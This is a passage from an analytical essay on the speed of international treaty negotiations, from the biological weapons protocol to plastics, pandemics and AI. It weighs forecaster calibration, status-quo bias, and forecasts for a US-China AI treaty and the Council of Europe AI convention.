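- states would declare the laboratories and factories that could most easily make biological weapons;
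- inspectors would visit some of these at random to check the declarations;
- a state could ask for an investigation of a site where it suspected a violation.

The negotiators had aimed to finish in 2001, according to *Verification woes*, an article in the Indian magazine *Frontline*. For a while they seemed likely to succeed. On 23 and 24 July, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states supported using the chairman's text as the basis for a final decision (Pearson, Dando and Sims, *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*).

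The next day the United States rejected the protocol. In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, argued that the system would not catch cheats and would put national security and business secrets at risk. He would not support the text "even with changes". American officials counted 37 problems with it. Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* cites an official close to the talks who said that no other country there opposed the protocol. After the rejection, most delegations saw no point in continuing.

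The American objection had some merit. A chemical weapons inspector can look for large stocks of a known poison, but a biological weapons programme can be small, with equipment that looks much like a vaccine maker's. A change of government probably mattered too. Secretary of State Colin Powell claimed that the Clinton administration would have reached the same conclusion. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated Clinton's policy on biological weapons, replied that it would have "embraced" the protocol. Both had a side to defend, and neither claim can be tested. Even with American support, the talks might have failed, because other delegations were still fighting over export controls.

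The shock of a biological attack that autumn did not make the United States government any keener on the protocol. Somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and journalists, and the convention's members met in Geneva in November while the attacks were still in the news. Tucker recounts that on the last afternoon the United States demanded an end to the negotiating group's mandate. This blocked consensus on a final declaration, and the chairman suspended the conference for a year to keep it from failing outright.

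More than 50 supporters could have adopted the text on their own, as the landmine campaigners had done four years earlier, but they didn't try. They may have thought a verification system was pointless without the country with the largest biotechnology industry, whereas a landmine ban did some good wherever a state accepted it.

### Plastics, late in 2026

In 2022 governments gave themselves two years to write a treaty on plastic pollution. They failed to agree on one in Busan in late 2024 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 25 November*, 2024). They failed again in Geneva in August 2025, at what many had hoped would be the last round, as IISD reported. The main dispute is over whether to limit plastic production or only deal with the waste. Plastic comes mostly from oil and gas, and a group of oil-producing states opposes production limits. Delegates also disagree about whether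 they may vote when they can't reach consensus. De-la-Torre and Walker (2026), in *Deadlock at INC-5.2*, attribute the failure in Geneva to deep geopolitical differences.

In October 2026 the chair of the talks thought a deal was possible in March 2027, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). Chairs have an incentive to be optimistic, but a narrower treaty might make a deal possible. The chair's latest informal text, which is likely to be the basis for talks in Nairobi in March, states that the treaty does not apply to hydrocarbons. Ocean Conservancy's *A Gut Punch*, a statement from an American environmental group on 2 December, condemned the text for abandoning the attempt to reduce plastic production. If oil producers accept this text, negotiators will have reached agreement by narrowing the treaty, much as Harriman and Hailsham did in Moscow.

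### The pandemic agreement and its annex

The COVID-19 pandemic was about as large a shock as could prompt a treaty. Governments responded by negotiating a pandemic agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025 after more than three years of work (WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025)). A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*.

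Governments had reached agreement by postponing the hardest question. Countries where a dangerous new virus appears are supposed to share samples and genetic data quickly, and in return they want a share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them. Governments left the terms of this exchange to an annex to be written later. The WHO explains that the agreement cannot open for signature until the assembly adopts the annex, so no state can join yet.

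The annex was still unfinished at the assembly of May 2026, which extended the talks for up to a year. Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHA79*, blame rich countries for refusing to require binding contracts when a company or laboratory receives a sample. They write for the Third World Network, which sides with developing countries in this dispute. In November 2026, after a ninth round of talks, negotiators reported "significant progress" and again promised to finish by May 2027 (WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026)). They have scheduled three more rounds between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*. Even if they succeed, the first signature will come more than five years after talks began.

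### The ten cases together

The five fast cases are on the left and the five slow or failed ones are on the right. A question mark means there is too little evidence to judge, and a dash means states never settled a threshold.

| Condition | Ozone 1987 | Landmines | Paris | Partial test ban | Accident notice | Chemical weapons | Full test ban | Biological protocol | Plastics | Pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
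| Harm or shock | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Agreed science | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cheap substitute | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Few producers | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Industry support | yes | no | no | no | ? | yes | ? | no | no | ? |
| Leading state | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
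| Deadline | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| No vetoes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Attainable threshold | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | – | – | no |
| Payments | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Every fast case had visible harm, a committed leading state and an attainable threshold. Four of the five slow cases also had visible harm and a committed leading state. These two factors may well be necessary for a quick treaty, but their presence should barely change a forecast. In the invented example above, the chance of a fast treaty rose only from 20 per cent to 24.

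Deadlines and agreed science were slightly more common in the slow cases than in the fast ones, but this doesn't mean that they delay treaties. Organisers set a deadline for almost every negotiation and can set another when they miss it, as they have for plastics and the pandemic annex. Governments that agree on the cause of a harm can still disagree about who should pay to prevent it.

Counting favourable conditions doesn't separate the fast agreements from the slow ones well either. The chemical weapons talks met seven of the ten conditions, as many as the ozone and landmine treaties, but took far longer. The partial test ban met only five, one fewer than the slower full test ban.

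The threshold separates the two groups best. Supporters could meet it in all five fast treaties, but in only one of the three slow cases where the question arises. This is partly circular, because a treaty counts as fast only if it has taken effect, and one with an impossible threshold never will. The comparison is still useful because negotiators choose the threshold and anyone can read it on the day of adoption. A forecaster in September 1996 could have seen that India was on the list of 44 and had just opposed the text.

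If we measure only the time to adoption, the full test ban and the pandemic agreement also count as fast, because each had a text within five years. Five of the seven fast cases then had a forum where one state could not block adoption, and none of the three slow cases did. It makes sense that the voting rule affects how soon states adopt a text, while the threshold affects how soon it binds anyone. But the Paris Agreement passed by consensus, and in Moscow in 1963 each of the three governments had a veto. Those vetoes caused little delay, probably because only three states had one.

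In every fast case, negotiators also avoided the demand that divided them, a feature missing from the usual list. They left out underground tests in 1963 and binding emission targets in 2015, and in 1987 they settled for halving CFCs. In Oslo, supporters of the landmine ban went ahead without the United States. The accident convention contained little to disagree about. In the slow cases, negotiators insisted on inspections, ratification by particular states, production limits or a deal about vaccines. This pattern fits all ten cases, which is a reason for suspicion, because "avoiding the demand" is flexible enough to cover almost any success. It also comes from cases whose outcomes were already known, so it needs testing on other treaties.

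Leaving out the hardest issue limits what an agreement can achieve. Harriman and Hailsham called the partial test ban a first step, and states took another 33 years to adopt a comprehensive one. The chemical weapons negotiators held out for inspections and got them, and their treaty did more as a result.

### Which codes could be wrong

Several codes depend on judgement. The ozone treaty gets a "no" for cheap substitutes because experts in 1987 expected replacement chemicals to cost several times as much as CFCs. Someone who counted the aerosol makers, who had already switched, might code it "yes". Cheap substitutes would then be present in three fast cases and no slow ones, making them look about as important as the threshold.

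The biological weapons protocol is coded "no" for a recent shock because the anthrax letters arrived after the talks collapsed, and "no" for leadership because no head of government risked much politically for it. A more generous coder would count the Iraqi weapons programme that UN inspectors uncovered in the 1990s as a recent shock, or the work of British diplomats as leadership. If both codes changed, all ten cases would have a recent shock and leadership, so neither factor could explain any difference in speed.

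Paris gets a "yes" for visible harm because of storms and heatwaves, though no single event prompted the agreement. Scientists had plenty of evidence about fallout by 1963, but the partial test ban gets a "no" for agreed science because an official American agency still disputed the danger. Lowering the five-year limit to four would make both Paris and the partial test ban count as slow, leaving only three fast treaties.

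Chance alone could produce much of the pattern in the table. Of the eight cases with a code for the threshold, two are coded "no", and both are among the three slow cases. That would happen at random about one time in nine, so with ten conditions we should expect about one to separate the groups this well by luck. Ten yes-or-no conditions can also combine in 1,024 ways, so ten cases are too few to show which combinations work.

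The cases are not a random sample either, since people remember the fast agreements for being surprising and the slow ones for being important. Hundreds of ordinary treaties on extradition, fisheries or customs forms are missing, and some of those may have been quick without meeting many of these conditions.

### What larger studies can add

Larger statistical studies avoid small samples but address somewhat different questions. Simonelli's study of negotiations and Vignoli and Onderco's study of ratification, for example, use features of governments and procedures that researchers can look up. Shocks, substitutes and industry support are much harder to code for hundreds of treaties, which is probably why most of the ten conditions rest on case studies.

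The studies of ratification also cover only adopted treaties, so they leave out failures such as the biological weapons protocol. They help explain why some states join sooner than others, but are less useful for explaining why some negotiations produce no treaty.

Spilker and Koubi found that demanding terms deter ratification. This finding is the most directly relevant to the ten cases because we would expect it if negotiators gain speed by leaving such terms out. Their data cover ratification, not the negotiations before it, but include far more treaties than the table, and the researchers were not trying to explain famous successes.

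## Do forecasters underestimate diplomatic breakthroughs?

Studies of ratification measure how quickly states join treaties. To find out whether forecasters expect agreement too rarely, we need to compare forecasts with outcomes across many events, including those where nothing changed. Researchers who have done this for political events in general have more often found that people expect too much change than too little. However, they did not analyze treaties separately in any of the studies discussed here, and there are reasons to think diplomacy might be different.

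### Three meanings of status-quo bias

People who think forecasters underestimate the chance of diplomatic breakthroughs often blame "status-quo bias". The term can mean a preference for keeping things as they are, a mistaken belief that things won't change, or a correct belief that they usually don't change.

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) studied preferences rather than forecasts in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. They gave questionnaires to 486 economics students in Boston and at Harvard. One question asked students to imagine inheriting money from a great-uncle and to choose among four investments. Some read that they had inherited cash, others that much of the inheritance was already in one of the four and that switching would cost almost nothing. Across the questions, students chose an option more often when it was already in place. If two options would otherwise have split the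 students evenly, the existing one would have won by about 59 per cent to 41. Other researchers later repeated four of the scenarios and found clear support for the bias in three.

Status quo bias affects people's choices rather than their predictions. Governments may have it too, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser expected it to be stronger in real organisations, where people have publicly committed to past decisions. If so, governments will reach fewer agreements than their interests alone would suggest, and a forecaster who predicts no change will be right more often.

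Forecasters underpredict change when they give it a lower probability than its actual frequency warrants. Expecting continuity is not an error if continuity is what usually happens. Suppose that of 100 deadlocked negotiations, 95 are still deadlocked a year later and five have succeeded. A forecaster who gave each a 5 per cent chance of success may seem wrong about those five, but the forecasts were right. We can't tell from one surprising treaty whether the forecaster made a mistake.

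### Forty treaties at 5 per cent

Suppose forecasters give each of 40 possible treaties a 5 per cent chance of adoption within five years, and these estimates are exactly right. They should expect two successes. The chance that all 40 fail is 0.95 to the power of 40, or about 13 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 87 per cent. A surprising treaty is therefore very likely even when forecasters have not underestimated the chances of any treaty.

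Six or more successes would be much harder to explain by luck. The table shows how often to expect different numbers of successes if the forecasts are right, if the true chance is twice as high, and if the forecasts are right on average but the treaties tend to succeed together.

| Treaties that succeed | True chance 5%, independent | True chance 10%, independent | 5% on average, with a shared cause |
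|---|---|---|---|
| none | 13% | 1.5% | 36% |
| 1 or 2 | 55% | 21% | 41% |
| 3 to 5 | 31% | 57% | 9% |
| 6 or more | 1.4% | 21% | 14% |

Suppose forecasters give each of 40 independent treaties a 5 per cent chance of success. If they are right, six or more will succeed only about 1.4 per cent of the time, so that many successes would suggest bias. But 40 forecasts are too few to detect a moderate error reliably. Even if the true chance were 10 per cent, six or more treaties would succeed only about one time in five. With 200 forecasts, 16 or more successes would happen about 4 per cent of the time if the true chance were 5 per cent, and about 85 per cent of the time if it were 10 per cent.

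These figures assume independence, meaning that one treaty's success doesn't make another's more or less likely. But many treaties depend on relations between the same few powers. The last column assumes a one-in-five chance of a thaw in those relations. Each treaty has a 17 per cent chance with a thaw and a 2 per cent chance without one. The average is still 5 per cent, but six or more successes are ten times as likely as under independence. A cluster of successes could therefore reflect one lucky thaw rather than many separate underestimates.

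States adopted three of the four famous agreements between 1987 and 1997, when relations between Washington and Moscow were unusually good. Forecasters who failed to predict that improvement could have been wrong about several treaties for the same reason.

### Calibration and the Brier score

Researchers check calibration by grouping forecasts by stated probability and comparing that probability with the share of events in each group that happened. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. If one treaty in twenty succeeds, a forecaster who gives every treaty a 5 per cent chance is perfectly calibrated but can't say which will succeed.

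The Brier score rewards forecasters for telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

The final crowd forecast on Good Judgment Open in 2021 gave a 20 per cent chance that governments would finish the Paris rulebook in Glasgow. They did, so the forecast scored (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If they had failed, it would have scored (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. A score of 0.64 is poor, but a calibrated crowd that gives 20 per cent to five events should expect to score 0.64 on one and 0.04 on the other four, for an average of 0.16.

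The Brier score barely penalizes forecasters for underestimating rare events. Suppose 5 per cent of proposed treaties succeed. A forecaster who always says 5 per cent will average 0.0475, and one who always says 1 per cent will average 0.0491. The second forecaster underestimates the chance of success by a factor of five but scores only about 3 per cent worse.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) also uses a logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. This score penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. In the same example, the forecaster who always says 1 per cent does about 21 per cent worse on it than the one who says 5 per cent. A good Brier score on questions about treaties is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster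 gives breakthroughs enough weight.

### Experts who expected too much change

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. According to the Journal of Accountancy, they answered 82,361 questions and did no better than dart-throwing monkeys. Tetlock and colleagues call this popular summary an exaggeration but confirm that specialists struggled to forecast better than people from other fields.

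According to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*, the experts Tetlock studied overestimated the probability of change, on average, and underestimated that of the status quo. Specialists made this error more than educated outsiders did, and it was worst among "hedgehogs", Tetlock's name for people who apply one big idea to everything. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that even simple rules that extended the recent past into the future outperformed the experts.

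But the same experts were too quick to rule things out. About 15 per cent of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of their "sure things" did not, according to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019).

These findings are compatible. An expert might consider 100 possible changes, call 60 of them impossible and give the other 40 an even chance, which implies 20 changes. If nine of the "impossible" changes and eight of the others happen, the total is 17. The expert has then overpredicted change overall but underpredicted it among the cases called impossible. Someone who says that a treaty will never happen may be making the same mistake, but we can't assume that 15 per cent of "impossible" treaties succeed, because Tetlock's questions covered many other kinds of event.

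The experts who get the most attention may also differ from those who follow treaties. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that experts get media coverage by being strident and claiming to know more than they do. A pundit may gain from predicting a coup, while a negotiator often gains from playing down the chance of a deal. So evidence that pundits overpredict doesn't rule out that diplomats underpredict.

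### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock and colleagues later checked some much longer-range forecasts from 1988 and 1997. The researchers had asked people how likely each country on a list was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, and in 1997 they also asked how likely various borders were to change. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

| | New nuclear powers | Border changes |
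|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 42 | 40 |
| Share that happened within 25 years | 12% | 23% |
| Average error over all periods | 2 points too high | 2 points too low |
| Average error over 25 years | 6 points too high | 3 points too low |
| Brier score over 25 years | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Brier score for always predicting no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The forecasters overpredicted one kind of change and underpredicted the other, so this study isn't evidence of a general bias in either direction. On both subjects, they did better than a rule of always predicting no change, because they gave higher probabilities to the changes that happened than to those that didn't. For border changes over 25 years, non-specialists gave an average probability of 41 per cent to those that happened and 14 per cent to those that didn't.

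The study was small, with 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. They had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and enter zero for anything below 5 per cent, so someone who thought a border had a 4 per cent chance of changing had to answer zero. About 65 per cent of the answers were zero, and the rounding could make forecasters look more dismissive than they were. The statistical evidence for the border error is also unclear. According to the text, the error is significant only over five years, but the interval in the table for 25 years also excludes zero.

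Border changes and nuclear tests aren't good substitutes for treaties. Negotiators can move a border, but many of the changes in the study followed wars or secessions, and a country can test a nuclear weapon without anyone else's consent.

### How the question can change the answer

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO allies and partner countries. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident, and they tended to judge false statements true.

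Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) describes how Friedman reversed questions to test whether officials lean towards accepting whatever statement they read. In some surveys, half the officials estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The two average probabilities would add up to about 100 per cent if officials had no such bias, and to more if they did.

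This example is about the past, but if the same tendency affects forecasts, the wording of a question about a treaty will matter. People would overestimate the chance of adoption if asked whether states will adopt a treaty by 2030, and the chance of failure if asked whether the talks will still be unfinished then. Forecasting sites usually ask the first kind of question, so this bias would lead their users to overpredict agreements.

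Overconfidence could have the opposite effect. Overconfident forecasters give likely outcomes too high a probability and unlikely ones too low, so they will underestimate the chance of a treaty when one is unlikely. Friedman's findings therefore suggest two biases that could partly cancel out, but don't show which would be stronger for treaties. They also suggest that training could help, since two minutes of it substantially reduced the officials' overconfidence.

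### Tournaments and betting markets

Between 2011 and 2015, an American intelligence research agency sponsored tournaments in which teams competed to forecast events in world politics. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can assign a probability to a unique event, such as a particular trade deal. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) mention the reply that every event is unique in some way, and that much depends on which events we compare it with. Their work aimed to show that people can improve at such forecasts.

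The tournament forecasters did much better than Tetlock's early experts. They were only about 3 percentage points more confident than their accuracy justified, and training and teamwork reduced the gap to 1 point. But these figures are averages over all questions, and the errors could be larger on a small group, such as questions about treaties. Researchers would have to analyze those questions separately to find out.

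A large share of "no" answers doesn't by itself show that people expect too much change. Forecasters often remark that most questions on public platforms resolve "no", and some draw that conclusion from it. But if 100 questions have an average forecast of 15 per cent, people overpredicted those events if ten resolve "yes" and underpredicted them if twenty do, even though 80 per cent still resolved "no" in the second case.

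A forecasting question can also resolve "no" because something changed. If the question is whether a country will remain in the Paris Agreement, "no" means that it left. Anyone using data from forecasting platforms would have to recode each question to show whether the outcome was a change. Platforms also tend to post questions about treaties when they are in the news, which may be when agreement is unusually close.

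Betting markets can overestimate the chance of an unlikely treaty. Studies of horse racing have often found a similar error, with bettors paying too much for horses that have little chance of winning. In treaty markets, the error can persist partly because traders earn so little by correcting it. Suppose the market price implies a 4 per cent chance of a treaty, and a trader thinks the real chance is 1 per cent. The trader can put up 96 cents to win 4 if there is no treaty, but if the question runs for four years, that is a return of only about 1 per cent a year before allowing for risk. Many traders would rather leave the money in a bank, so the price can stay too high.

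*Empirical calibration of Polymarket*, a post analysing a large betting site, gives an average Brier score of 0.025 a day before markets close. It cites scores of about 0.15 to 0.20 for the Good Judgment Project's best forecasters, but warns that they answered harder questions. About three-quarters of the prices in the data were below 5 per cent, mostly for losers in contests with many candidates. A market can score very well by giving each of thirty hopeless candidates a 1 per cent chance, which is little evidence of how well it would predict the outcome of a deadlocked negotiation. By the day before a treaty deadline, delegates may also have settled most of what was uncertain a year earlier.

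### AI forecasters

By mid-2026, the best AI systems could forecast about as well as top humans on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In that spring's Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about fifty questions on subjects such as elections and possible wars, humans took the first two places and an AI system came third. But in Metaculus's four direct comparisons between mid-2024 and mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots every time, and by wider margins in the last two.

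As the essay acknowledges, we know much less about how well these systems forecast long-range or very unusual events, and a treaty on a new subject is often both. Two of the systems gave probabilities of 1 and 2.2 per cent for a verified treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, but a single unresolved question can't show whether such forecasts are too low.

Treating agreement between the systems as confirmation is also risky. The same two systems put the chance of American respiratory infections halving by 2040 at 7 and 8.8 per cent, and a human expert put it at 5 to 10 per cent. All three may be right, but AI forecasters usually run on a few leading models and read many of the same web pages. If those sources underrate a possibility, several systems can underrate it together.

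The methods of successful forecasting bots offer some indirect evidence. In a survey of entrants in Metaculus's autumn 2025 bot tournament, 40 per cent of the makers of the top fifteen bots said they calculated base rates explicitly, compared with 7 per cent in the bottom half of the winners. Among the winners, bots that kept their forecasts within set limits also tended to score better. A very confident mistake can cancel many small gains, so the limits may help mostly by reducing the loss when a bot misreads a question, though they would also prevent it from treating a treaty as impossible.

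### Hidden support

Even if people overpredict political change in general, they may underpredict treaties because they can't see much of what matters in a negotiation. The economist Timur Kuran described a similar problem in *Now Out of Never* (1991), where he tried to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many people hid their dislike of the government, and each would protest only if enough others did.

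The same reasoning applies to governments. Suppose ten are considering a ban on a weapon. The first supports it openly whatever the others do. The second and third will each join once two others have, the fourth once three have, and so on up to the ninth, which needs eight. The tenth will never join. The first government remains the only public supporter, because none of the others will join when there is only one.

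Now suppose the second government privately decides that one other supporter is enough. It joins the first, which gives the third the two supporters it wanted, and the ban soon has nine. A small change in one government's position has produced a large majority. An observer who knew only the public positions would have seen one supporter both before and just after that government changed its mind.

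Governments sometimes hide their preferences. American and European negotiators worked out a compromise on the Montreal Protocol over dinner, but neither could propose it because of their instructions. Anyone who judged the prospects for agreement from their official positions would have been too pessimistic.

Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, describe how a new standard of behaviour can spread among states. At first, campaigners have to persuade governments one by one. Once roughly a third of states have accepted the standard, others follow quickly, partly because they want to be seen as respectable members of the international community. Finnemore and Sikkink call this a norm cascade. One of their examples is the landmine ban, which about 60 states supported in May 1997 and about twice as many signed that December.

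The one-third mark is only a rough guide, and which states make up that third also matters. Well over a third of states voted for the ban on nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state joined. States can also leave agreements in cascades, as when five European states moved to leave the landmine ban within weeks of one another.

These theories explain why a particular agreement may be surprising, but they don't show that forecasters are biased. A careful forecaster who knows that some deadlocks hide growing support, but not which ones, can give each a modest chance of ending in agreement and be right on average. Forecasters underestimate breakthroughs only if they overlook hidden support or give it too little weight.

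### Secret talks and long deadlocks

In 1993, public talks between Israeli and Palestinian delegates in Washington were making little progress while other negotiators secretly worked out the first Oslo accord in Norway. An outsider who extrapolated from the Washington talks would have missed the breakthrough. But secret talks that fail often stay secret, so outsiders know more about the successes and can easily overestimate how often negotiators are secretly reaching a deal while public talks are deadlocked.

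A long deadlock can also mislead people about what kind of treaty is possible. In early 1963, it was right to doubt that the superpowers would soon agree to ban all nuclear tests, but they agreed to a narrower ban that summer. Forecasters who consider only the treaty under discussion may give too little thought to a more limited one. Still, many deadlocks continue, as in the talks on autonomous weapons, so predicting further failure is often the best guess.

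A better-documented reason for underprediction is that people tend to underestimate how small chances add up over time. If a treaty has a 3 per cent chance of being agreed each year, and failure in one year doesn't affect the next, its chance of being agreed within ten years is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. Someone who sees the same deadlock every year and thinks "about 3 per cent" may give a similar answer for the whole decade.

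Tetlock and colleagues found signs that forecasters underestimate how much risk accumulates over long periods. They calculated what each person's five-year forecast implied for 10 and 25 years if the risk stayed constant. Most people who had started at 10 per cent or more raised their later estimates by less than this calculation implied. The researchers note that the risk may not have been constant, although they doubt that this explains the results for 1997 to 2022. If forecasters treat treaties the same way, they will underpredict breakthroughs mainly over long periods, even if their forecasts for the next year are sound.

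Readers risk making too much of these explanations. LeCompte reports Tetlock's finding that imagining a scenario makes it seem more likely, especially when it involves change, and that the effect is stronger for experts than for educated outsiders. Someone who has just read about secret talks and hidden majorities can easily picture how the next treaty might happen, and may therefore overestimate its probability.

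### What data would settle the question

The cases discussed so far include mistakes in both directions. Kennedy was pessimistic about a test ban less than three months before he got one, while the diplomats of 1988 expected a chemical weapons treaty too early. It would be easy to collect only the overly pessimistic forecasts.

A proper test would begin with proposals rather than treaties, so that it included the failures. Researchers could list every mandate to negotiate that governments adopted in a given period. Each January, they could ask forecasters how likely each mandate was to produce a treaty that would be adopted, and one that would enter into force, within one, five and ten years. The forecasters would have to be able to answer 1 per cent or less, unlike those in the 1988 and 1997 studies. Half should be asked how likely these outcomes were not to happen, to reveal any tendency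 to agree with the wording. The forecasters should also predict other political changes, to show whether any error was specific to diplomacy or applied to change in general.

Collecting enough independent cases would be the hardest part. Five annual forecasts about the same plastics treaty are not independent, and many treaties depend on the same relations between major powers. Milewicz and Snidal's list of major treaties contains only 66 adoptions in more than sixty years, so a large study would need to include obscure agreements on subjects such as fisheries and customs. Forecasters may handle those differently from a treaty that involves national security.

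Researchers could start with old newspapers and diplomatic cables, which contain many dated predictions, though usually in words rather than numbers. AI systems could help find these predictions, but they could not easily replace the forecasters of 1987, because their training data includes what happened later and they can't reliably exclude it from their forecasts. With enough recorded forecasts, it would be simple to compare the predicted chances with how often treaties succeeded. If treaties given about a 5 per cent chance succeeded 10 per cent of the time, forecasters should double such estimates, and if only 2 per cent succeeded, they should more than halve them.

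## Forecasts of an AI agreement, and how they have fared so far

Forecasters have published probabilities for an international agreement on AI since at least 2024, and we can compare these with several announcements that governments have made since. The probabilities range from 1 to 71 per cent. Much of that range comes from differences in the outcomes and deadlines being forecast, though forecasters also disagree about the prospects.

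### Party to a treaty, or only a signatory?

Metaculus has two questions about an "AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development". The first, *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024), opened on 12 March 2024 and is about whether the US and China will be bound by such a treaty. The second, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed*, is only about whether both will have signed one. Neither title specifies how strict the controls must be.

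In October 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave a 20 per cent chance that both countries would be parties to an AI agreement by 2030. A year later, Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* listed that question at 16 per cent, alongside a question about signing at 26 per cent.

| Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party to a treaty | 8 October 2024 | – | 20% | 30% | 37% |
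| Signed a treaty | 22 January 2025 | 19 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Party to a treaty | 4 July 2025 | – | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Party to a treaty | 15 October 2025 | 22 | 16% | 25% | – |
| Signed a treaty | 15 October 2025 | 26 | 26% | 40% | 50% |

The 2025 part of the first question closed on 1 January 2025, so "2030" probably means by 1 January 2030.

A state normally signs a treaty before it ratifies, so the forecasts for being a party should be lower than those for signing, but the gap is oddly small. Assuming both groups of forecasters held the same beliefs in October 2025, they saw a 62 per cent chance that the two countries would be bound by a treaty by 2030 if both had signed it by then. The implied figure for 2035 is almost the same. But Vignoli and Onderco's model predicts that a state takes about seven years to ratify, and the US Senate has never approved the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban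 Treaty, which the United States signed in 1996.

Sixty-two per cent would be reasonable for an executive agreement like the one Obama used to join the Paris Agreement, but it is far too high for a treaty that has to pass the Senate. The forecasters may have had an executive agreement in mind, but it seems at least as likely that they gave little thought to ratification, or that the two questions attracted different people.

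With so few forecasters, the numbers can also move just because new people answer. Between January and October 2025, the forecast for signing by 2030 fell from 35 to 26 per cent, and the one for 2040 fell from 71 to 50 per cent. Seven more people had answered by October, and if they were pessimistic, they could have caused most of the fall without anyone else changing their mind.

The October forecasts also differed from January's in implying that the yearly chance would fall after 2030. The January forecasts almost exactly matched a constant chance of a little over 8 per cent a year, which gives 35 per cent by 2030, 58 by 2035 and 73 by 2040. The October forecast for 2030 implied about 7 per cent a year. That rate would give 48 per cent by 2035 and 64 by 2040, but the forecasters gave only 40 and 50.

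Tetlock and colleagues found a similar flattening in their 25-year study, and suspected that people underestimate how small risks add up. If that happened here, the forecasts for 2035 and 2040 are too low. But the forecasters may have had a good reason to think a treaty was most likely early on. For example, a country that pulls far ahead in AI would have less to gain from an agreement.

### Narrower questions

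In Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* (2026), people bet play money on whether official talks between the US and China will lead, by the end of 2027, to a joint statement committing both countries to the same technical test of AI safety. The statement must name the test or specify its method. A general promise to work towards safety would not count, nor would an agreement to recognise each other's standards.

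The page shows a 25 per cent chance, but this is not a crowd's forecast because nobody had placed a bet. The rationale published with the question gives 7 per cent. An automated system that turns research papers into forecasting questions produced it in April 2026, when about 21 months remained. The rationale gives "materially higher" odds for vague bilateral language about safety.

A verified treaty to slow AI down would be harder to agree on, and the two AI forecasting systems described earlier put its chances at 1 and 2.2 per cent. Two governments could monitor AI development without slowing it, so a treaty might satisfy the Metaculus questions and still fall well short of this. These figures come from different forecasters and dates, so we can't use them to measure precisely how much the wording matters, but it is clear enough that stricter wording lowers the forecast. Someone who quotes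 "the chance of an AI treaty" without the wording could defend almost any number below 50 per cent for the next few years.

Metaculus' *US-China AI Treaty?* shows that forecasters thought a treaty depended heavily on relations between the two countries. Eleven people gave a treaty a 1 per cent chance if the United States banned TikTok or forced its sale, and 5 per cent if it did not. The ban-or-sale condition was met, so Metaculus annulled the 5 per cent forecast. The 1 per cent forecast counted, and the two countries did not agree a treaty.

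### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, calls its Framework Convention on AI the first legally binding international treaty in the field. It says that one committee began studying the feasibility of such a treaty in 2019 and another began drafting it in 2022. The United States, Canada and Japan took part as observers, and several other non-members also took part, but China did not. Foreign ministers adopted the text on 17 May 2024, Agence Europe reported.

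The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires parties to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people a way to complain about violations. Parties must also consider whether to ban particular uses. But the convention excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights or democracy. Much of the training of a new model would therefore fall outside the convention.

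The EU and nine states, including the United States and Britain, signed on the first day, 5 September 2024. Ratification has been much slower. The European Parliament gave its approval on 11 March 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May, according to a later Council of Europe announcement.

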